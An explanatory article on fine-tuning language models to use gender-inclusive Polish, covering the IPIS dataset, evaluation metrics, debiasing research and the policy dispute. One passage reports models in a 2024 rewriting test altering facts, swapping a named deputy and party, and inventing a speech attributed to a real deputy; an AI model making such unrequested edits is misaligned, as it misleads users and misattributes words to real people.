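# Teaching a language model a social norm by supervised fine-tuning: the case of gender-inclusive language

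## Instruction tuning and the generic masculine in Polish

Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on requests paired with the responses its developer wants. It is also called instruction tuning because its main use is getting models to carry out instructions, such as translating or summarising a text. It can also teach a model a social norm, which is a rule about how people should speak or act. The developer writes responses that all obey the norm and trains the model on them. Wróblewska and Żuk (2025), two researchers at the Polish Academy of Sciences, tried this with gender-inclusive language. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, they trained seven open models on hand-made examples of Polish that does not use masculine words to refer to everyone.

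### Gender in a Polish sentence

Every Polish noun has a grammatical gender, whether or not it names a person. *Śliwka* (plum) is feminine, *pomidor* (tomato) is masculine and *jabłko* (apple) is neuter. Adjectives, numerals, pronouns and verbs have to match the gender of the noun they go with, as Wróblewska (2025) explains in *PolEval 2025 Task 2*, an overview of a public competition on inclusive Polish.

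Most Polish nouns for people come in pairs, such as *nauczyciel* (a male teacher) and *nauczycielka* (a female teacher). The feminine noun refers only to women, but standard Polish also uses masculine nouns like *nauczyciel* for a mixed group, a person of unknown gender, and sometimes a woman. Linguists call this the generic masculine. Wróblewska and Żuk give the example "niemiecka polityk, Ursula von der Leyen", where the adjective "German" is feminine and the noun "politician" is masculine, although both describe the same woman.

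Majczyk (2025), in *Less is More*, the report on the winning entry in the competition's proofreading task, uses a sentence that shows the problem in six words:

> Nauczyciel powinien przygotować się do lekcji.

It means "The teacher should prepare for the lesson". Nothing in it suggests that the teacher is a man, yet two of its words are masculine: the noun *nauczyciel* and the verb *powinien* (should). An inclusive version is:

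> Nauczyciel\*ka powin\*ien/na przygotować się do lekcji.

The star marks the end of the part that the masculine and feminine forms share. *Nauczyciel\*ka* combines *nauczyciel* and *nauczycielka*, and *powin\*ien/na* combines *powinien* and *powinna*. A writer who dislikes stars can write out both forms, separated by a slash. The verb has to change along with the noun, because *nauczycielka powinien* joins a feminine noun to a masculine verb and is ungrammatical. The other four words stay the same because none of them has a gender that depends on the teacher.

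A list of job titles with their feminine forms would not be enough, because changing a noun also means changing the words that agree with it, and some masculine nouns should not change at all. Majczyk gives the example of a sentence about the Polish men's volleyball team winning the world championship. Adding women to it would make it false. To rewrite a text properly, a model has to work out who the words refer to, and sometimes the text alone does not contain enough information to do that.

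The generic masculine is correct in standard Polish, so the case against it is about fairness. Wróblewska and Żuk call the dominance of masculine forms discrimination by linguistic means, and note that the Council of Europe encourages its member states to remove sexism from language. Majczyk cites psychological research to argue that masculine forms bring men to mind, which disadvantages women who apply for jobs. In one of the cited studies, however, Magdalena Formanowicz and colleagues (2013) examined how *feminine* job titles affect the way people judge women applicants, and they classed this as a side effect of gender-fair language. The study is therefore awkward support for the claim that the masculine form causes the harm.

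Polish usage is changing anyway. Wróblewska writes that only a few years ago *minister* was used for both men and women, but *ministra* is now in use for a woman who holds the office.

### Why models repeat the masculine

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

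The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers train the model on billions of words, largely from the web. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside its network, to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. The penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01.

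Over a large body of text, the total penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 95 out of 100 Polish sentences about an unspecified teacher use *nauczyciel* and the other five use some inclusive form. The best prediction is then 0.95 for the masculine. If the developer also sets the model to choose the most probable token every time, 95 in 100 becomes 100 in 100, and the minority usage disappears from the output altogether. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic holds for any majority.)

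This procedure does not distinguish how people write from how they ought to write. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with an English sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". A model trained on enough such sentences may link professors only with male pronouns.

Polish gives a model many more chances to pick up a pattern of this kind, since English marks gender sparsely and Polish marks it on verbs and adjectives as well. Most training text is in English, though, so a multilingual model learns about gendered nouns from the much smaller share in languages like Polish, and most of that share uses the generic masculine. Wróblewska and Żuk also worry that models could affect how people use Polish. People now write and translate with these models, and a model that keeps producing the older usage could slow a change that Polish speakers have already begun.

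### Training on requests and responses

A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French. Instead of translating the phrase, it produced a plausible continuation, an English sentence about the dog crossing the road.

Instruction tuning fixes this by changing the text the model trains on. Developers collect requests, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and follow each with a good response. The model still predicts one token after another. For a request $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training lowers the sum

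$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

that is, the penalty for each token of the response, given the request and the part of the response that comes before it. This is the textbook version. Wróblewska and Żuk kept the default setting of their training software, which also counted the tokens of the request.

One of their own examples shows what such a pair looks like when the response carries a norm. The request asks the model, in Polish, to edit a text so that nothing in it hurts or excludes anyone. The text is a news item about the 24-member jury of a piano competition, and its first sentence contains this phrase:

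> 8 Polaków, pianistów i pedagogów

In English: eight Poles, pianists and teachers. All three nouns are masculine. In the response that the model has to learn, the phrase becomes:

> 8 Pol\*aków/ek, pianist\*ów/ek i pedago\*gów/żek

Before this training, a model would give a high probability to the ending *-aków* after "8 Pol", because standard Polish uses that ending there. The training example has a star there instead. Each pass over this example and thousands like it makes the star more probable in similar contexts.

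The rest of the item is harder. The next sentence refers back to the jurors only through a verb that agrees with them, *mieli* (had), and the response changes it to *mi\*eli/ały*. Later, the word *laureat* (prize winner) stays masculine because it refers to one man, the pianist Emanuel Ax. The pair contains no rule, and the request doesn't mention gender, so a model trained on such pairs has to learn both the change and its limits from many instances.

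Wróblewska and Żuk used only supervised examples, which show a model what to write. They did not use preference alignment, a different stage of training that pairs a chosen response with a rejected one and so also shows the model what to avoid. They started from models that already had general instruction tuning from their developers, so the "untuned" models in their comparisons can follow requests but have had no training on the gender-inclusive norm.

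### Prompting instead of training

A developer can also try to get a model to follow the norm without changing its weights, by including the norm in the prompt.

One way is to use a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before whatever the user types. Wróblewska and Żuk wrote one for inclusive Polish that specifies which expressions exclude people and what to replace them with. Majczyk counted 3,167 characters in the Polish version, nearly seven times the average length of the texts to be rewritten in the training data (466 characters).

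The other way is few-shot prompting, in which the developer puts a few worked examples into the prompt and the model continues the pattern. A prompt with instructions but no examples is zero-shot. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer, and that even examples with wrong answers can help. This matters for gender-inclusive language because it is easy to show the format (stars and slashes) in three examples but hard to show how to judge whom a noun refers to.

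A prompt affects a model only while it is in the conversation, so each new conversation has to supply it again. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect, whatever it turns out to be, is present in every later conversation with that model. This explains why anyone would pay for training when a page of instructions is nearly free.

### Counting right and wrong changes

To test whether this works, researchers compare a model's rewritten text with one that a person has corrected. Accuracy, the share of all words that come out right, is a poor measure here because most words in a text need no change. A model that copied the teacher sentence unchanged would get four of its six words right. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Logistic Regression* (2025) illustrates the problem with a program that searches a million social media posts for the 100 that mention a certain brand of pie. If the program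 labels every post "not about pie", it is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

Two other measures cover only the changes. Precision is the share of the model's changes that are right, and recall is the share of the needed changes that the model makes. The best model that Wróblewska and Żuk trained, an 11-billion-parameter version of the Polish model Bielik, had a precision of 63.93% and a recall of 56.26%. At those rates, in a text that needs 100 changes, the model would make about 88 changes, of which 56 would be right and 32 wrong. It would miss 44 of the needed changes.

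F1 combines the two figures into one, as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 63.93 \times 56.26}{63.93 + 56.26} = 59.85$$

The ordinary average would be 60.1, close to the F1 score because precision and recall are similar here. When they are far apart, F1, which is their harmonic mean, stays near the lower one. A model that makes very few corrections, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 10%, has an average of 50 but an F1 of only 18, which seems fairer because it misses nine out of ten errors.

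BLEU and chrF, two further scores from machine translation research, measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how far a text overlaps with a reference text. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words in the model's text that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the text is too short. chrF counts short runs of characters instead, and measures both how much of the model's text is in the reference and how much of the reference is in the model's text. In proofreading, these scores mainly measure whether the model has left alone the text that needed no correction. In the training data that Majczyk describes, the corrected texts are on average only about 3% longer than the originals, so a model that changed nothing would probably still score high on both.

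### What "inherent" would have to mean

Wróblewska and Żuk published their work in August 2025, together with the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS), the examples they trained their models on. The examples cover two tasks, rewriting standard Polish as inclusive Polish and translating between inclusive Polish and English. They claim that this training makes gender inclusivity an "inherent feature" of the models.

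That is a stronger claim than "the model can rewrite a text inclusively", and it has several parts. The most modest is that the model follows the norm when a user asks it to. The rewriting task tests this part, since every request in it is for an inclusive text, though the wording varies.

Wróblewska, setting out the aims of the later competition, wanted inclusivity to be an inherent property of a model, not an optional add-on. The model would then have to follow the norm unasked, since a user who requests a letter to parents or a summary of a school's rules will usually not mention gender. Wróblewska and Żuk had some reason to hope that it would. They built on work by Jason Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that models tuned on more kinds of instruction also did better on tasks they had not been trained on. But that finding is about following instructions in general. Writing *nauczyciel\*ka*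 in a letter that nobody asked to be inclusive is a different kind of transfer and needs its own test.

Training a model to use inclusive nouns could also affect its fluency, accuracy or other abilities, because it adjusts weights that the model uses for every other task. Wróblewska and Żuk measured inclusivity and translation, but left possible losses in fluency, coherence and meaning to future research.

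## How teaching a norm differs from reducing bias

Wróblewska and Żuk distinguish their work from debiasing, or bias mitigation, which means reducing a measured unfair difference in how a model treats or describes groups. They say other researchers look for a bias and correct it afterwards, while they build inclusivity into the model during training. The main difference, however, is what the developer wants to change. Bias mitigation succeeds when a gap between groups shrinks, while teaching a norm succeeds when the model shows a desired behavior more often, so a model can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

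### Two invented models

Suppose a Polish hospital tries out two models. It asks each for 100 notices to all its surgeons, 100 stories about a nurse and 100 stories about a surgeon. The main character of every story must have a name.

Model A always uses inclusive forms, so all its notices address the *chirurg/chirurżka*, the masculine and feminine nouns for a surgeon. In its stories, though, 95 of the nurses but only 10 of the surgeons have women's names. Model B gives women's names to half of the nurses and half of the surgeons, but its notices use only the masculine *chirurg*.

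| | Notices with an inclusive form | Nurses with women's names | Surgeons with women's names | Gap between the two jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Model B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A developer who checked only the notices would think model A needed no more training. More training on notices would do little to change its stories, because the notices contain no names. Model B treats men and women alike when it invents a character, but it still uses masculine forms to address the whole staff.

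A developer could defend a target other than zero for the gap. Most nurses are women, so one developer might want stories that match the real workforce and another might want an even split. The norm does narrow one gap by definition, the one between how often masculine and feminine nouns appear, because every *chirurg/chirurżka* brings the two counts closer together.

Researchers have found real models that resemble model A. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) drew on a psychological test that measures how quickly people react to pairs of concepts, and found stereotyped associations in models that had passed existing bias tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) describes the same pattern in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The norm these models had learned was to avoid openly biased statements, not to use inclusive wording,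 but their conduct had also improved more than their associations. Newer models can reason before they answer, which reduces only some implicit biases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Debiasing during training

Much debiasing happens during training, so timing doesn't distinguish it from teaching a norm. A well-known example is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu and colleagues proposed in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). A program copies the training text and swaps the gendered words in the copy, and the developer trains the model on both versions. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". With both sentences included, the data associates cleaning kitchens no more with women than with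 men.

The simplest version swaps the words in 124 gendered pairs wherever they occur. A more careful version leaves a word alone if it refers to someone with a proper name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". It also uses grammar to decide whether "her" becomes "his" or "him".

Applying this method to the Polish sentence about the teacher preparing for a lesson would produce a copy that begins *Nauczycielka powinna* instead of *Nauczyciel powinien*. The feminine noun would then be as common as the masculine one, but neither sentence contains a form that covers both women and men, so a model could not learn to write *nauczyciel\*ka* from them. Although the method is applied during training, it reduces the gap between masculine and feminine forms without teaching the inclusive norm.

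Other debiasing methods also work during training. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, mention giving biased examples less weight and using human feedback to steer a model away from harmful answers. A developer can also introduce a norm after training by putting it in a system prompt, as Wróblewska and Żuk did for some of their comparisons.

They do not keep to their own distinction, because they also describe their method as a "systematic solution to mitigate gender bias". That description is fair if by bias they mean the dominance of masculine forms. But they did not measure whether their models still associate jobs with one sex, so they may have built something like model A.

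### Neutral English text and stereotypes

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether inclusive wording in the training text also reduces stereotyping. They worked in English, where inclusive wording usually removes the gender from a word, as in *chairperson*.

They first searched 200 million tokens of web text for nouns containing gendered parts such as *-man*, *-girl* or *man-*. *Spokesman* occurred 44,004 times and *spokeswoman* 14,044 times. After removing false hits such as *ramen* and *boycott*, they manually chose a neutral replacement for each word. *Crewman* became *crew member*, *hitman* became *assassin* and *man-crush* became *crush*. The resulting catalogue has 692 pairs, including plurals.

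They then made a small training set of about 514,000 tokens from news, web pages and Wikipedia, keeping only lines in which they had replaced a word. In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They fine-tuned GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and PHI-1.5, all small models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, on each version for one or three passes through the data.

Three tests measured the effect:

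- CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, and 50 means no preference.
- RedditBias compares sentences from Reddit, such as one about a mom or a dad who is devoted to cleaning. A negative score means that the model finds the stereotyped version more natural.
- HONEST asks the model to complete phrases like "the sister should work as a" and counts hurtful words in the completions.

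The table shows the scores before training and after three passes through the version with both changes.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias (gender) | HONEST (women and men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.87 → 54.20 | −1.28 → −1.54 | 14.0% → 12.4% |
| PHI-1.5 | 55.73 → 51.91 | −1.83 → −2.71 | 7.9% → 9.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.15 → 49.04 | −0.50 → 0.22 | 3.5% → 2.8% |

RoBERTa improved on all three tests. PHI-1.5, the newest of the models, improved on the first and got worse on the other two. GPT-2's improvement on CrowS-Pairs amounts to about seven of the 262 sentence pairs, too few to support a firm conclusion. Its RedditBias score got worse here but improved to −0.77 after a single training pass, so the outcome also depends on how long the training lasts.

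Bartl and Leavy conclude that the method tends to reduce stereotyping, but they acknowledge that bias tests often give conflicting results. Bartl's doctoral thesis, *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models* (2025), calls neutral training text a promising approach. That description seems about right to me for RoBERTa but too generous for PHI-1.5.

None of the three tests measures whether the models now write *chairperson* themselves. Bartl and Leavy trained models on text that follows a norm but tested them only for bias. Wróblewska and Żuk also trained on such text, but they measured how well their models followed the norm and did not measure bias.

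### Preferred and rejected answers

In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce bias. They made about 8,000 short dialogues, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A public dataset already had this format, but they examined 3,154 of its examples on gender and found that 293 of the preferred answers were biased.

The dataset was built from 3,843 sexist or biased texts in two earlier collections and 404 passages from books about gender. GPT-3.5 turned these into questions and wrote a neutral answer to each as the preferred one, while a Llama 2 model without safety training wrote the rejected one. Human evaluators judged 99.7% of the preferred answers free of gender bias, but found bias in only 50.4% of the rejected ones. The other rejected answers were unbiased but lower in quality, so a model trained on these pairs could partly learn to write better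 answers in general.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO lowers the penalty

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

$\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the penalty is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. The penalty falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

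Zhang and colleagues asked people to rank the answers of three versions of Llama 2, giving three points to the least biased. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.51 after training on GenderAlign, 1.91 after training on the older dataset and 1.58 with neither. The effect on assumptions about jobs was smaller. One test measures how closely a model's choice of "she" for an occupation follows the real share of women in it. The average strength of that correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.372 in the 7-billion model and from 0.592 to 0.546 in the 13-billion one. In the invented hospital, most of the gap between nurses and surgeons would probably remain after such training.

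GenderAlign is hard to classify as either teaching a norm or reducing bias. Its preferred answers all follow a norm of answering neutrally and not endorsing sexist remarks. One of its four categories of bias is discriminatory language, which includes wording that leaves people out. The developers taught the norm to reduce bias, and they tested mainly for bias. The classification depends on what a project aims to do, and some projects aim to do both.

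### Effects on other biases

Reducing one bias can make another worse. Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments, applying four debiasing methods to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. In each experiment, they targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four.

They used StereoSet, a test that gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. Their main score combines two percentages:

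$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is how often the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and SS is how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The best possible score is 100, which requires an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50.

The score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on the other biases in 31.5%. A lower score does not always mean more bias, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If debiasing brought its SS to a perfect 50 but lowered its LMS to 70, its score would drop to 70 even though it had lost its stereotypes.

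None of the four methods was ordinary fine-tuning, and they also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Three of them lowered the model's preference for the relevant stereotypes in fewer than half of the runs. The most successful, which edits some of the model's weights, did so in 72.5% of runs.

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with DPO on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They then tested the models on other gender questions and on eight more kinds of bias, including age, religion and disability.

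In one BBQ question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say which teacher is good. The right answer is "not answerable". In another version, the text gives a reason to prefer one teacher, and the model should base its answer on that reason.

Across both kinds of question combined, accuracy rose for every bias in all three models. But on the ambiguous questions alone, all three got significantly worse on physical appearance, and Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability.

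The cause is unclear. The training may have made the models more willing to commit to an answer, which helps only when the text contains one. But then they should also have done worse on the other ambiguous questions, and on average they did slightly better. Some of Mistral's overall gain came from learning the answer format, since it had often failed to reply with a single letter before training. Paraschou and colleagues also trained and tested the models on questions of the same form, so they could not fully separate learning about gender from learning about the test.

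Neither study trained a model on inclusive wording. Their results give developers who teach a model a wording norm a reason to test it for other biases, but don't show how large any effect on those biases would be.

### Who wants the norm

Most people accept that a model should not treat someone worse for being a woman, even if they disagree about how to measure such treatment. But not everyone accepts that the Polish masculine noun *nauczyciel* ("teacher") leaves women out when it refers to teachers of any gender. A developer who trains a model to avoid the generic masculine is therefore taking a side in a dispute, and needs some authority for doing so.

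Besides the Council of Europe, Wróblewska and Żuk cite the European Parliament's 2018 guidance on gender-neutral language. They call language "gender-neutral" if it indicates no gender and "gender-inclusive" if it explicitly marks all genders. European support for fairer language is not a reason to choose one over the other. They taught their models gender-inclusive language because they think a fully neutral Polish would be largely unnatural.

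In Poland, an amendment to the Labour Code by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, requires employers to use gender-neutral job titles and job advertisements (*Ustawa z dnia 4 czerwca 2025 r. o zmianie ustawy*, 2025). It took effect on 24 December 2025 and was still in force in September 2026. The labour ministry interprets "neutral" broadly. According to Infor.pl's *Nowe zasady ogłoszeń o pracę* (2026), it accepts the paired feminine and masculine title *nauczycielka/nauczyciel* and lets employers choose among several solutions. When a member of parliament asked whether even *osoba* (person) might break the rule because it is a feminine noun, the ministry answered that employers may use it.

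The law covers far less text than a fine-tuned model would produce. According to Infor.pl's *MRPiPS*, the ministry says the duty applies to recruitment and not to contracts or internal rules, although courts could interpret it differently. The state's classification of occupations still had only masculine titles in February 2026, as Rzeczpospolita's *Problem z neutralnością płciową w sferze publicznej* pointed out. If Wróblewska and Żuk's training worked as they hope, a model would also use inclusive forms in contracts, stories and private letters, and an employer's duty to word job advertisements in a certain way is not a mandate for that.

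In March 2026, opposition members of parliament introduced a bill to repeal the rule, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy* (Sejm, 2026). They argue that the rule does nothing for equal access to work, makes advertisements harder to read and exposes employers to disputes over purely linguistic mistakes. They would rather the state enforce the existing ban on discrimination. They also object that parliament added the rule in committee without consulting employers or workers.

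The sponsors cite widespread public opposition but give no figures. By contrast, in a survey by the job site Pracuj.pl, described in Infor.pl's *Rekrutacja 2026*, 67% of respondents expected the new rules to have good effects, though only 28% had known that the rules were coming. Among women, 36% said that a neutral title would encourage them to apply, compared with 27% of men. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and Pracuj.pl has its own dictionary of neutral titles to promote.

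Opponents also argue that masculine nouns are generic in Polish and so exclude nobody. If readers understood them that way, the training would have little to correct. Leszko, Cisłak-Wójcik and Formanowicz (2025), in *Assessing the use of feminine professional titles among women in Poland*, start from the opposite finding, that masculine forms for mixed groups lead people to think of men. The disagreement is partly about how people read these nouns, which experiments can test, though how much a developer should do about it is a separate question.

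Many Polish women do not use feminine titles for themselves. In two representative surveys, Leszko and colleagues found that about half of the women used them, but only a third of those with a job did. Working women who identified strongly with other women were more likely to use them. The researchers suggest that women who don't use them may fear a backlash, or may not want to evoke the stereotype that women are less competent.

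There is evidence that this fear is reasonable. In 2013 experiments by Formanowicz and colleagues, people rated a woman who applied for a job under a feminine title less favourably than one who used the masculine title. This suggests that feminine forms do not always help the woman they describe. The generic masculine may still harm women as a group, however, and the penalty might fade as feminine titles become ordinary.

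Wróblewska and Żuk want their models to replace masculine words for women with feminine ones where these exist. If a woman who calls herself *dyrektor* (director) asked such a model to edit her CV, it might change her title to *dyrektorka*. A developer who adopts a norm for groups and unknown people does not have to extend it to how a particular woman describes herself.

The US federal government has moved against some norms of this kind. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology that can distort a model's output. The order concerns the language models that federal agencies buy. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* summarises it as barring developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in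 a model's outputs.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*, it came into force on 11 March 2026 and lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the office extends it. Training a model on a wording norm is intentional, so a company selling such a model to an agency might have to argue that the norm is not ideological. A Polish employer could use the same model to comply with the law.

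### People whom paired forms leave out

Some people object that paired forms, such as the Polish *nauczycielka/nauczyciel*, name women and men but leave out people who are neither. Bartl and Leavy criticise language that assumes only two genders, because models that learn it can misrepresent or erase non-binary people. English writers can avoid this problem more easily, because *chairperson* and "they" fit anyone.

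Wróblewska and Żuk's scoring program expands every star or slash into the full masculine and feminine forms before comparing a model's text with the reference. A model therefore gets the same credit for a star as for writing "male and female teachers" in full, even though a star can stand for more than two genders.

A model can treat women and men equally in German and still serve other people badly. *GRUFF* (2026) tested whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person when the text also mentions someone else. It found no difference between masculine and feminine pronouns, and only weak stereotyping. Results were mixed for newly coined pronouns and for inclusive articles and nouns, which a test comparing only women with men would have left out. The models had particular trouble with *en*, a pronoun that a German society for gender-neutral language recommends.

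## Stating the norm and writing the examples

A developer who wants to train a model on a norm must first write the norm down in enough detail that two people correcting the same text would make similar changes. Poland has no official standard for gender-inclusive wording, so the team behind IPIS wrote its own. Wróblewska, Lewandowska and colleagues explain it in *Koncepcja form równościowych z asteryskiem inkluzywnym* (2025), published in the journal *Język Polski*. They offer it as a proposal and say they are not urging anyone to use it, but a developer who trains a model on IPIS adopts it for everyone who uses that model.

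### The written rule

Wróblewska and Żuk condensed the article into the system prompt they used in some of their tests. They tell the model to act as an editor and follow four steps: identify the genre of the text, find the expressions that exclude someone, replace them with forms that suit the genre, and make the surrounding words agree grammatically.

The prompt treats the generic masculine as excluding in all three of its uses, which are for a mixed group (*pacjenci*, patients), for an unspecified person (*student*) and for a particular woman (*dyrektor Kwiatkowska*, who should be *dyrektorka*). But Polish occasionally uses feminine nouns for everyone. Wróblewska and colleagues point out that a 2011 act on nurses and midwives uses only the feminine *pielęgniarka* and *położna*, except in one article that also gives the masculine titles. They think the whole act could use paired feminine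 and masculine titles. An editor who followed the prompt strictly would not change the act, because the prompt does not list feminine nouns as excluding.

The prompt permits five replacements, depending on the genre:

| Replacement | Example | Speech | Forms and legal acts | Stories | Academic and press articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined pair | *pacjenci i pacjentki* (patients) | yes | only when addressing the reader | yes | yes |
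| Slash | *student/studentka* | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Asterisk | *pracowni\*ków/czek* (of workers) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Osoba* (person) phrase | *osoby uczestniczące w spotkaniu* (people taking part in the meeting) | no | yes | no | no |
| Neutral noun | *personel medyczny* (medical staff) | no | yes | no | no |

In the asterisk notation, the masculine ending comes first because it is usually shorter. The asterisk normally follows the last shared letter, but it must not split two letters that spell one sound. *Lekarz* and *lekarka* (doctor) share the letters *lekar*, but the correct form is *leka\*rz/rka* because *rz* is a single sound. The notation allows a third, non-binary ending, as in *urzędni\*k/czka/cze* (official), but the prompt covers only masculine and feminine ones.

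The words that agree with the noun change too, as in *rolniczki/rolnicy strajkowały/strajkowali* (the farmers went on strike). Pronouns in later sentences also change, so after a text mentions a *student\*ka*, that student's absence is *jego/jej absencja* (his/her absence). Polish has special numerals for mixed groups. Five candidates are *pięcioro kandydat\*ów/ek*, while *pięciu* is used for men.

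Wróblewska and Żuk forbid all other edits, so the model may not paraphrase the rest of the text or add anything that the inclusive forms do not require. The ban has a practical reason, because models have made such edits. In 2024, Wróblewska and colleagues asked nine models to rewrite articles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and transcripts of Polish parliamentary debates, using a long prompt with the rules and some examples. One of the models, Bielik, replaced a male deputy, Paweł Kowal, with a female one, Joanna Mucha, and also changed the name of the party. Another, Llama, inserted a short speech in favour of inclusive language and attributed it to a different deputy, though he had never made it.

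The prompt departs from the article in a few places. Wróblewska and colleagues advise against asterisks in stories because asterisks look too formal, while the prompt permits them. Their summary table permits neutral wording in stories and articles, but the prompt does not. The table also advises against full pairs in forms and legal acts, where the prompt permits a slash. The article keeps the generic masculine in some verbs, such as *umówili się* (they arranged to meet) about a woman and a man, where an inclusive form would be ungrammatical or change the meaning. The prompt has no such exception.

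A more serious omission is that the prompt has no exception for women who choose not to use a feminine title, even when a woman is editing her own CV. Wróblewska and colleagues write that everyone has the right to decide how language expresses their gender, and that other people should respect this choice. The prompt could have included the exception, and the annotators could have written examples of it.

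### What an IPIS example contains

The 2024 experiment also supports training. Only one of the nine models, Mixtral, matched its forms to the genre, and most of those that tried the asterisk made mistakes with it. Wróblewska and colleagues concluded that a description and a few examples were not enough, and that models might need many more examples during training. All nine models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model could do with the same prompt.

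Each IPIS proofreading record has three main fields: `prompt` (the request), `source` (the text in standard Polish) and `target` (the inclusive text that the model should write). Two more fields identify the record and the collection the text came from. Translation records also give the languages of the request, the source and the target. Czajka (2025), in *Lightweight IPIS Instruction Tuning of Bielik-7B for Gender-Inclusive Polish↔English Translation*, mentions another field that presents the same material as a chat.

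No field records the genre of the text or the reason for a change, so during training the model can infer these only from the texts. Researchers also cannot easily count how many examples teach the *osoba* phrase or how many correct the title of a particular woman.

*IPIS* (2025), the dataset's card on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the source texts. They include the EU Charter, the two main EU treaties, the Polish constitution and seven sets of rules, mostly from the team's own institute. The rest comes from a balanced corpus of written Polish and from parliamentary debates. The list is heavy on official language, although Wróblewska and Żuk say that the inputs closely resemble what real users would ask for. It doesn't mention e-mails, CVs or job advertisements, but the balanced corpus may contain some.

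The translation examples cover an even narrower range of texts. The card lists an English version only for the three EU documents, so these examples presumably all come from them. Wróbel (2025), whose *Prompt-Based Gender-Inclusive Polish-English Translation* reports on the winning entry in the competition's translation task, describes the final test as EU legal text. A model could learn from such examples how to translate "workers" in a treaty and still translate a letter from a school badly.

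According to the card, two annotators manually rewrote each text that contained excluding expressions, and a senior annotator checked the results. If both versions were valid, the team kept both to give the model more variety. The 23,532 training examples for proofreading therefore cover a smaller number of texts, as few as 11,766 if every text had two accepted versions.

The Charter examples show this variety. In one record, the title of Article 27 has a joined pair, *pracowników i pracownic* (of workers), and the text below it uses slashes. In a record for Article 28, Wróblewska gives an asterisk form, *pracownic\*y/e*. A model trained on both records could reasonably use any of the three notations in a legal text. That suits a developer who only wants women to be visible, but a public office that wants consistent documents would have to choose one notation and rewrite the examples to match.

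### The requests

The team wrote 260 versions of the proofreading request and assigned them to the texts at random. Varying the wording should keep the model from tying its new behaviour to one fixed sentence. The translation request has between 127 and 324 versions, depending on the languages.

The papers on IPIS quote three of the 260 requests. One is to turn the text into its inclusive version. Another, in the jury example, is to edit the text so that nothing harmful or excluding remains. The third, which Majczyk quotes, is to produce an inclusive version *if* the text contains anything excluding or harmful. All three therefore ask for the norm in some form. The other 257 probably do too, since Wróblewska and Żuk define the task as proofreading for gender inclusivity, but neither the papers nor the card lists them.

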